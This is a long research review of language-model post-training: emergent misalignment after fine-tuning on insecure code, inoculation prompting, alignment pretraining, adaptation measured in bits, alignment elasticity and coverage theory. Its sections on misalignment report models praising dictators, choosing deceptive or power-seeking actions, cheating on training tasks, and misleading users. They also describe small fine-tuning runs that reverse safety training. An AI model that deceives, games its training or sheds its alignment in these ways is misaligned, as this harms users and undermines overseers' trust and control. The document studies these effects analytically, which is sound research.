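The best-known test of the account came from an unexpected result. After Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives rates of roughly 20% for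 GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the prompts asked for the same insecure code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. On the persona account, slipping a vulnerability into a customer's program suggests that the writer is careless or malicious, but writing one for a class when asked to does not.

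Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, with secure code as the control. GPT-4o scored the answers to the eight questions for alignment on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
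| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Insecure code did far more damage in every case, although the Qwen models also lost some alignment after training on harmless code.

Costa and Vicente then looked for changes that selection alone would not cause. They told each model to play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about morality. If training changes only how likely the model is to select each persona, a prompt that specifies the persona should bring back the old answers. Instead, the share of GPT-4o's answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Repeated answers from the same persona also became less consistent. The models showed no detectable loss on MMLU, so this was not a general decline in ability. Training on insecure code seems to have made the models worse at playing many personas,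 as well as changing which ones they select. The questionnaire can't rule out the alternative that a darker Assistant was playing all 100 parts.

Nadaf compares two explanations for why the training changes answers to unrelated prompts. The examples may be evidence about a character that the model already represents, or training may happen to move weights that also affect unrelated answers, as shared gradients would suggest. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical responses, with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and extracted the few directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the extracted directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

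This is strong evidence that the effect works through the directions in that model. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning selects a persona learned in pretraining, because the model had already been through post-training and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's judged answers also did not reproduce the original control result. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

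Another of his results fits the persona account better. When he spread a fixed amount of bad data across four subjects, broad misalignment increased. Bad medical advice could come from someone who is ignorant only of medicine, but bad advice on four subjects suggests a generally reckless adviser.

If a hidden character drives behaviour in several domains, the rates in those domains should also rise together. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found such a pattern in five models. They trained each one on unsafe or sycophantic responses in one domain and measured how often the trait appeared there (p) and in another domain (q). Across many training settings, the rates closely followed

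Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. For a given pair of domains, different models mostly fell on about the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first domain.

### Inoculation prompting

If emergent misalignment comes from what the examples imply about the Assistant, changing what they imply should prevent it. Suppose a malicious assistant inserts a vulnerability half the time without being asked, and a helpful one does so 1% of the time. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50. If the prompt asks for a vulnerability and both assistants would supply one 90% of the time, even thousands of examples leave those odds unchanged.

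This is the reasoning behind inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training prompts and omits that instruction when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried it on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to write in capitals but still replied in English.

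They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples in three datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Misalignment fell sharply in all three, yet the models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The prompt's meaning mattered, because a description of the hidden errors in the code worked, while a similarly worded prompt that left them out did not.

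Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt "explains away" the malice, as the persona account predicts. They also offer a simpler mechanism, in which the prompt makes the responses less surprising, so the loss is smaller and training changes the model less. The two explanations are hard to separate because a prompt that accounts for a response also makes it more probable. Neither fits very well with the finding that, after inoculation, a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment, although it had not appeared in training and contains no instruction to be malicious. Inoculation therefore seems to confine some of the change to certain contexts instead of preventing it.

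### Changing how pretraining portrays AI

The account also predicts that an assistant's behaviour will depend on how pretraining documents depict AI, because the Assistant is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and then mid-trained on 50 billion. The models differed only in their training material about AI. The training data for two of them included generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. The base models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action.

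| Material about AI | Scenarios matched by added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All versions then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million conversations, but this did not erase the difference. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. However, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse by people, not AI systems that deceive or seek power, so they provided little evidence about those traits.

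The version with added bad behaviour fits the account less well. After post-training, it was less misaligned than the model pretrained on ordinary text, although some versions that received such documents only late in training stayed more misaligned. Perhaps a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. Marks and colleagues oversimplify when they cite the study as showing that malign portrayals lead to a more malign assistant. Good portrayals also did not protect models from emergent misalignment. All the scenarios offered two fixed options, so they measure what a model predicts an AI would choose more than what it would do over a long task.

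MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) targeted a more specific association, the one between cheating on training tasks and bad character. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), they found emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat, and it disappeared when they used pretraining-style documents to break the association. This supports the account better than most results do, because the researchers changed what cheating implied and the generalisation changed with it.

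The effect of fine-tuning data depends on whom it is about. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on prompts and responses generated from the same content did. A villainous response in the Assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the Assistant's character than a story about a villain.

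### Objections to the account

Gradient descent is not exact Bayesian updating. Under Bayes' rule, repeating an example adds no evidence, and the order of examples doesn't matter. But LIMA's training repeated the same 1,000 examples 15 times, and in *Alignment Pretraining* documents about AI had a larger effect on base models when they came late in training. Exact updating would also favour one persona much more strongly. If each of 6,000 insecure programs were 1% more likely to come from a malicious persona than from a harmless one, the odds of the malicious persona would grow by a factor of about 10²⁶. Yet most of the answers in Betley and colleagues' experiments were not misaligned.

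When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers of each model, unsafe behaviour spread less from the last three layers than from the first three. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope β was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. But sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. The examples were the same whichever layers were trained, and so was the evidence they provided about the Assistant, so the training method can also affect how far a behaviour spreads. Bayes' rule is therefore best used to predict the direction of a change, not its size.

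A more basic worry is that researchers can usually name a persona that fits a result after seeing it. If training on insecure code had left models harmless, they might have said that most people who write insecure code are careless but mean well. Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment even after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it is not obvious what persona would link those tastes to malice. Costa and Vicente also cite evidence against a general switch to an evil persona, since models prompted to be evil show a different pattern of misbehaviour across questions than fine-tuned models do.

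The account is easier to test when researchers establish the link between a behaviour and a character in advance. Tan and colleagues taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" in Spanish, and found that an inoculation prompt relying on this association worked only after the model had learned it. Measurements taken before fine-tuning can also help test the account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning help predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards.

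Heavy reinforcement learning may also produce behaviour that no character in the pretraining data has. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random starting weights. Hassid and colleagues trained randomly initialised models on worked solutions, and those models had no earlier personas to select from. Marks and colleagues accept that longer post-training could make models less like personas. They add that their account did not seem to predict behaviour any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression, not a measurement.

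They also describe how training could produce deception without a deceptive character. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a persona who lies, or it could switch to a persona whose knowledge ends in 2020 only when that subject comes up. In the second case no persona lies, but the system as a whole still misleads its users, and studying the Assistant's character would not reveal why.

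## Measuring adaptation in bits

Studies of how little it takes to adapt a base model report their results in units that are hard to compare: 1,000 examples for LIMA, 13 parameters for TinyLoRA, and a prompt with three sample answers for URIAL. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all of these into the length of a computer program in bits.

### Task complexity

In their definition, a task T consists of a set of inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a rule that scores each output. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

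C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

A program that solved 90% of the problems unaided would probably be very long, since it would have to process English as well as do arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it had access to a language model's weights, θ. The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ with that access, and the weights do not count towards the length. The difference,

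I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b. For example, if a 4,000-bit program takes a model to 70% on a task, the model is (4,000, 70%)-adaptable to it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these terms to restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that, for many complex tasks of practical interest, a pretrained model is adaptable with a small b and a high δ. This version no longer mentions format, so even a change in how a model reasons counts as superficial if a short program can produce it.

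### Three kinds of program

No procedure can compute these complexities exactly, but any program that reaches δ gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues build three kinds of program, each with a Python script and a file of data or weights.

When there are few training examples, the program carries them in compressed form, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the test questions. It compresses the examples with arithmetic coding, which uses a model's predictions to shorten a text. Each token takes about as many bits as its training loss, so a 100-token solution takes 100 bits at an average of one bit per token. The same solution would take about 1,700 bits if the model assigned equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens. The program decodes a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decode the next batch.

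The program stores the weights of a trained adapter that has few parameters, such as a LoRA update, at 16 bits per weight. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA also learns how many parameters each layer needs and how precisely to store them.

To adapt the model with a good prompt, the program stores a few examples, compressed in the same way, and places them before each question. The model's weights stay fixed.

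In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain why a program can contain data instead of a trained model. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Bob has the training questions, and Alice sends him the answers one at a time, each compressed with the current model. After each answer, both make the same update. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without her sending him any weights.

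Only the finished program counts towards the length. An adapter trained on 395,000 examples adds the same length as an adapter of equal size trained on ten, so only the first kind of program directly measures how little training data is enough.

### The shortest programs found

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on GSM8K mathematics, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys simple rules, such as using only lowercase letters. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems.

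| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| All three models, IFEval | just over 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) | each model's best |

(BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.)

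The second mathematics program is about 275 times as long as the first but scores only six points higher. Even the first is mostly code. The scripts for prompts and small training sets take up roughly 2,800 to 3,700 bits, leaving about 650 to 1,500 bits for the examples. That is far too little to teach a model English and arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. Some of the improvement probably comes from seeing the expected answer format, as it did in the experiments that trained on a single problem.

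Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, small training sets at intermediate lengths, and adapters at the longest. However, this order partly reflects the choice of adapters. TinyLoRA's 13 parameters take up only 208 bits, and *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning closes. With updates this small, adapters might also do well at short lengths.

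### Replies to two criticisms

Raghavendra and colleagues argued against the superficial alignment hypothesis by showing that performance keeps rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition allows for this because it assigns a separate complexity to each target score. A few hundred bytes are enough for Olmo 3 32B to reach 72.2%, while a score near 100% might require vastly more information. This removes the contradiction but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A steadily rising curve fits the new version as well as a flat one does, unless someone specifies in advance what length counts as small and what score counts as high. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set these thresholds because they see no principled way to choose them.

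Chen and colleagues found that training only the output layer recovers just part of the improvement in mathematics, and concluded that the rest is not superficial. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor highly accurate. Output layers are large, and the one Chen and colleagues trained for Llama 2 7B would take up about 262 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a linear layer can read it out.

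The reply refutes the claim that reasoning requires a lot of new information, but not Chen and colleagues' narrower finding that some of the improvement depends on changes before the output layer. A prompt of a few hundred bytes can change what happens in every layer, so a short program may do the same.

### Random, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B with random weights, after pretraining, and after post-training, to find out what each stage of training contributes. The table gives the best scores they report at any program length, and the length at which the pretrained model scored best.

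| | Random | Pretrained | Length for pretrained best | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 1.1% | 67.6% | 625 kilobytes | – |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval | 26.6% | 68.5% | 3.1 megabytes | – |
| SmolLM3, mathematics | – | 58.4% | 6.2 gigabytes | 82.8% |
| SmolLM3, IFEval | – | 49.6% | – | 70.5% |

Pretraining made high scores possible, but reaching them could take a long program. After post-training, scores were higher, and program length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes). Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pretraining easy to access.

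The 6.2-gigabyte figure is almost certainly much too high. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, or roughly 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so this program is in effect a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. A program that contained the training data and repeated the training could produce much the same copy. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put that dataset at about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes, which is more than 1,500 times smaller than the fine-tuned copy.

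The comparison may also overstate the effect of post-training. The "pretrained" checkpoints come from the end of the first pretraining stage, before mid-training. For SmolLM3, the later stages of pretraining used 3.2 trillion tokens, about 85 times as many as Vergara-Browne and colleagues count for post-training. The post-training data for both models also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the result, and they also ran the comparison on translation and a logical inference dataset to separate out its effect. But the figures above all come from GSM8K and IFEval.

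Even without these problems, the drop in program length would not show that post-training brings out existing abilities, because teaching the model a completely new skill would produce the same drop. After training, the skill would be in the weights, which don't count towards the length, so a very short program would be enough to use it.

### Lengths are upper limits

There may be much shorter programs that nobody has found. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find some by combining a small training set with a few extra parameters that set how strongly each batch changes each layer. This did not improve on their best programs, which could mean that those programs are close to the shortest possible or that this method doesn't work.

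The adapter programs could be shortened the most. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained LoRA adapters to memorise random sequences of 64 tokens. With 2,048 possible tokens, each sequence contains exactly 704 bits that no model could predict, so any reduction in the sequence's code length must come from memorisation. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, far less than the 16 bits per parameter that Vergara-Browne and colleagues count.

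Useful behaviour can be stored in even less space. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, compressed trained adapters to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement on new examples. For mathematics, that file needed 0.41 bits per adapter weight with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At those rates, an adapter file would be 15 to 40 times smaller than at 16 bits per weight.

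The number of bits needed also depended on the combination of model and dataset. Of three datasets, one on labelling financial reports needed the fewest bits for six of the seven base models, but Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer for mathematics. This variation supports defining complexity relative to a particular model.

Not all the bits in an update are useful. David and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with the right answers but reasoning taken from other problems. The model's GSM8K score fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they heavily compressed the same update, the score rose to 82.9%, above the original model's. Most of the recovery came from reducing the update's magnitude, so the training seems to have moved the weights in a partly useful direction but much too far.

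Supervised fine-tuning also stores details that have nothing to do with the task. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with demonstrations and with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples when it learned from demonstrations. When the researchers planted two-digit secrets in the data, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secrets' bits. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so received no reward for it. This fits Morris and colleagues' explanation of why imitation needs larger updates.

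For programs that carry training data, Donoway and colleagues offer a way to separate what a model learns from what it merely reads. Their excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to send the i-th answer during training, n is the number of answers, and L_test is the average number of bits the finished model needs for an answer it has not seen. Suppose that Alice sends 1,000 answers at an average of 200 bits, and the finished model still needs 150 bits for each new one. She has sent 200,000 bits, but only 50,000 of them count as learning that carries over to new examples. The rest describe details that the model could not have predicted even after training. If the labels are random, the expected excess is zero, however much the model memorises.

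### What the lengths leave out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat every Python library as part of the machine, so library code doesn't count toward a program's length. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding an entire solution in a library, though they did not do this themselves. Switching to another general-purpose machine provably changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed 4,358 bits. The figures for the shortest programs therefore mean little outside this setup, although comparisons between programs written for the same setup are safer.

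A short program is also weak evidence that the model contains much information about the task if the task is easy without the model. To show that the model contains a lot of this information, researchers need C(T_δ) as well as C(T_δ | θ), but nobody has a good way to estimate C(T_δ). They can reasonably assume that it is large for mathematics and translation. Some of IFEval may be much simpler, because the score depends only on obeying the rules. For instance, an empty response satisfies a rule against commas. Models with random weights scored up to 26.6%.

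Donoway and colleagues propose distinguishing elicitation from teaching by how the information absorbed per example changes as the dataset grows. When a model only has to learn which of its existing abilities to use, the first few examples provide most of the information and later ones add little. If a task requires many separate pieces of knowledge, the information absorbed per example can rise until the data cover nearly all of them. If each random example covers one of 100 equally common pieces, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. A model learns the answer format early whether or not it has the ability, which complicates the comparison, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself.

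In principle, a single label can identify one rule among many. Suppose a model considers 1,000 rules equally likely, and 999 of them predict "no" for some question while one predicts "yes". The label "yes" then identifies the rule and carries about 10 bits, although a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average. *Bits That Count* reports that when training elicits an ability, a few bits in a single example can often produce a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. However, Donoway and colleagues' own examples are simplified models of learning and do not prove that real networks follow the same curves.

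### How long a small change lasts

If a few kilobytes can change a model's behaviour, a similar amount of later training might change it back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that this reversal happens easily because pretraining data vastly outweigh alignment data. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity".

Their theorem treats a model as a program that compresses three datasets: a large one, D₁, for pretraining, a small one, D₂, for alignment, and an even smaller one, D₃, for later fine-tuning. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, then for large k and small l

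dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl ),

where Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. Adding later data therefore affects the model's fit to the alignment data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. For SmolLM3, k is about 6,000 if only supervised fine-tuning counts as alignment. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but if one is 6,000 times as stiff, it stretches by a millimetre while the other stretches by six metres.

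The theorem is weaker support for Ji and colleagues' conclusion than it appears. It treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, so the order of training has no effect, whereas in practice the most recent data can have a disproportionate effect. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, an assumption they name as their main theoretical limitation. They also define γ as a constant minus the compressed length, so a higher γ means better compression, but they interpret a rise in γ as a loss. At most, the theorem shows how fast the two fits change relative to each other, not that the fit to the alignment data gets worse.

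The experiments therefore matter more. In the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They then trained earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones, and later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Some gaps were sizeable, such as 0.167 against 0.235, while others were as small as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The pattern fits a pull towards the base model, but earlier checkpoints might just write more predictable text.

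In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B to continue film reviews positively, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained the models on a smaller number of negative reviews. Models that had seen more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. The pattern was the same in a test with safe and unsafe answers and in a version of the film experiment with the negative reviews first, so the effect does not depend on the first behaviour being desirable. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in checkpoints with more pretraining.

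These results show that a small amount of fine-tuning can reverse an earlier change, but the reason is less clear. Larger and better-pretrained models may learn faster from any new data, including data that contradict what they learned before. A return to pretrained behaviour should also have brought all the models to about the same level, so it doesn't explain why those with the most positive training ended up with lower scores than the others. The fast relearning that Huang and colleagues observed suggests that some trace of the alignment remains.

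Reweighting gives a simpler reason to expect alignment achieved with little data to be fragile. If post-training multiplies the odds of one response over another by 148, later training that divides them by 148 restores the original odds, and the formula gives no reason to expect the second step to be harder than the first. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also suggest using their measure to judge the risk of releasing a model's weights, based on how much the weights shorten the shortest program for a harmful task. To do this, researchers would also need to know how long the shortest program is without the model.

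Ji and colleagues suggest that cleaning pretraining data could make alignment last, though they consider it expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* gives this idea some support by showing that early data had lasting effects, although the post-training in that study was not designed to remove them.

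## Coverage: what pretraining has to supply

Small datasets seem to work best when the base model already gives good responses a reasonable probability. Research on coverage concerns how much probability is enough, and how much more training a model needs when it starts with less.

The simplest case is reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check. Suppose the model writes 64 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A prompt is useful only if at least one response passes, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce.

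| Chance that one response passes | Prompts with at least one pass | Out of 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 62 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0064% | 0.06 |

If the chance of passing is one in 1,000, the model has 62 prompts to learn from, and passes become more common as it improves. If the chance is one in a million, it would probably have none, and a developer would need about 16,000 prompts to expect one useful prompt.

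### Pretraining as an amount of data

An early way to measure what pretraining supplies was to express it as fine-tuning data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, calculated how much data a model of the same size would need to match a fine-tuned model's loss if it started from random weights. The difference from the actual fine-tuning data is the "effective data transferred". For example, if a pretrained model needs 1 million tokens to reach a loss that a randomly initialised model reaches with 50 million, pretraining was worth 49 million tokens. When fine-tuning data were scarce, this amount followed a power law,

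D_T = k · D_F^a · M^b,

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data, M is the number of parameters, and k, a and b are fitted constants. Hernandez and colleagues believe that b reflects how general the model is and a how close the two kinds of text are.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) returned to the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and fitted a different formula to the loss after fine-tuning:

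loss = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E.

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. G is the "transfer gap", which remains however long pretraining lasts. If G is large, more pretraining cannot replace fine-tuning data. The study extends the 2021 law more than it tests it, because it used one model size and could not check how transfer depends on the number of parameters. It also notes that another formula might fit better.

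Both laws predict average loss, which can be a poor guide to whether a model will ever produce a good response.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure designed for that purpose. Let π be a source of good responses, such as an expert, and let π̂ be the pretrained model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = P( π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ),

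where x is a random prompt and y is a response drawn from π. In words, it is the share of the expert's responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the expert does. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage. If each prompt has exactly one good response, Cov_64 is the share of prompts on which the model gives that response a probability of 1/64 or less.

The measure is closely tied to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. N draws will probably include a given response if its probability is well above 1/N and miss it if its probability is well below that. So when each prompt has one good response, Cov_N is roughly the share of prompts on which best-of-N fails.

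Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N to come close to the expert. If Cov_M is at most one half, 2M · ln(1/ε) samples bring the average reward to within Cov_M + ε of the expert's. For M = 10 and ε = 1%, that takes 93 samples. They also prove that coverage is necessary in a weaker sense: for any model and expert, there is some pass-or-fail task on which best-of-N falls short of the expert by at least half of Cov_2N. A model with poor coverage may still do well on other tasks, for instance when many responses that the expert would never write also pass.

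### The tail and the average

Developers usually judge pretraining by its average loss. This loss is the sum of an amount that no model can avoid and the KL divergence between the source of the text and the model, which is the average of log(π/π̂). Cov_N measures how often log(π/π̂) is very large. A model can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other, as in this invented example with one right response per prompt.

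| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right response | 10% on every prompt | 99% on nine prompts in ten, one in a million on the rest |
| KL divergence | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Cov_64 | 0 | 10% |
| Prompts solved with 1 sample | 10% | 89% |
| Prompts solved with 64 samples | 99.9% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and is far better for a user who asks once. But model A is the better starting point for reinforcement learning, because it can earn a reward on almost every prompt.

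A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage, since

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

whenever N is greater than e. The trouble is that the KL divergence adds up over all the tokens in a response. If the model's predictions contribute an average of only 0.01 per token, the total for a 1,000-token response is 10. To guarantee a Cov_N of 10%, N would then have to be about 10⁴⁴. If that guarantee were close to the truth, no base model could write a long, correct answer.

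### Why next-token training does better than its loss suggests

Chen and colleagues explain the gap with an example in which the source has two possible responses, one of which appears 0.1% of the time. A training set of 500 examples has a 61% chance of missing the rare response. If it does, the best-fitting model gives that response zero probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.1%, because the model has missed only that response. With 10,000 examples, the model will very probably give the rare response at least half its true probability, which makes Cov_N zero for every N above 2.

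The general theorem relies on a similar argument. Each training example that the model makes N times too unlikely lowers its log-likelihood by log N. A model with poor coverage would do this on many examples and fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so maximum-likelihood training would not produce it. The argument depends on how many examples the model badly underestimates, not by how much, so response length hardly matters. For a simple model with d adjustable weights on top of fixed features, Cov_N falls roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples, while its KL divergence can grow in proportion to response length.

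The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, and that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and post-training. It also describes the best-fitting model, which training may not find. Chen and colleagues show that plain stochastic gradient descent can give worse coverage on longer sequences, and that normalising the gradients removes this problem in their setting. They speculate that Adam has a similar benefit.

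Most importantly, the pretraining text must contain good responses. Suppose 10% of the responses in the text are correct, and the model underestimates the probability of 1% of the text by a factor of at least N/10. The error with best-of-N can then be ten times that 1%, or 10%. A model that has learned its training text well can still have poor coverage of a task if the text contains few good responses to it.

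### Coverage in a graph puzzle

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers that had to find a path through a graph. Between the start and the target were eight layers of four nodes each. In two of the layers, two nodes led onwards, so each graph had four valid paths. The path in the training data was always chosen by a rule about odd and even numbers. The rule pointed one way in 90% of the graphs and the opposite way in the other 10%, and the two kinds of graph were too hard for the model to tell apart.

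During fine-tuning on this mixture, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage improved at first and then got worse, because the model fitted the common graphs better by giving up probability on the rare ones. For small N, both measures predicted about equally well how often one of N samples matched the right path. For large N, coverage was the better predictor. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence also gave worse results than a tournament, which compares checkpoints by how often each one assigns much too little probability to responses that are likely under another.

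In a simplified calculation, a model that cannot tell the graphs apart minimises its KL divergence, at 0.33, by giving the two rules probabilities of 90% and 10%. An even split raises the divergence to 0.69, but it also raises the chance that ten samples include the rare graphs' path from 65% to 99.9%.

A further experiment used graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers, and 5% of the graphs followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while coverage stayed the same. If the model guesses between two nodes in half of the layers, log(π/π̂) for a hard graph is 2.8 with 8 layers and 8.3 with 24, but either graph counts as one miss when measuring coverage.

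The researchers designed these puzzles to make the two measures diverge, so the puzzles show that average loss can mislead, but not how often it does in practice. Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for real text, because the true probability of a response is unknown. The measure also depends on exact wording. A model that reaches the right answer in different words from the expert's can score very poorly on coverage, so for mathematics Chen and colleagues suggest a version based only on the final answer.

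### Labels and samples

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) examines whether a clever algorithm can make up for a weak base model by searching for good responses more efficiently. It counts the responses that somebody has to score separately from those that the model has to generate. It measures coverage by C, the largest factor by which maximising a penalised reward raises any response's probability.

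The number of scores does not have to depend on C. If an algorithm looks for informative responses, the number it needs can depend mainly on the complexity of the reward. However, the number of generated responses must be at least roughly C, up to a ceiling set by the KL penalty, unless the algorithm scores a sizeable share of all possible responses. The proof uses a single prompt with one hidden good response. Guessing weights that would make that response likely is hopeless when there are many dimensions to search, so the algorithm has to keep sampling from the base model until the response appears, which takes about C attempts.

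Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and runs efficiently when coverage is good. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but requests scores only when the two responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. Drawing more samples improves the result without requiring more scores.

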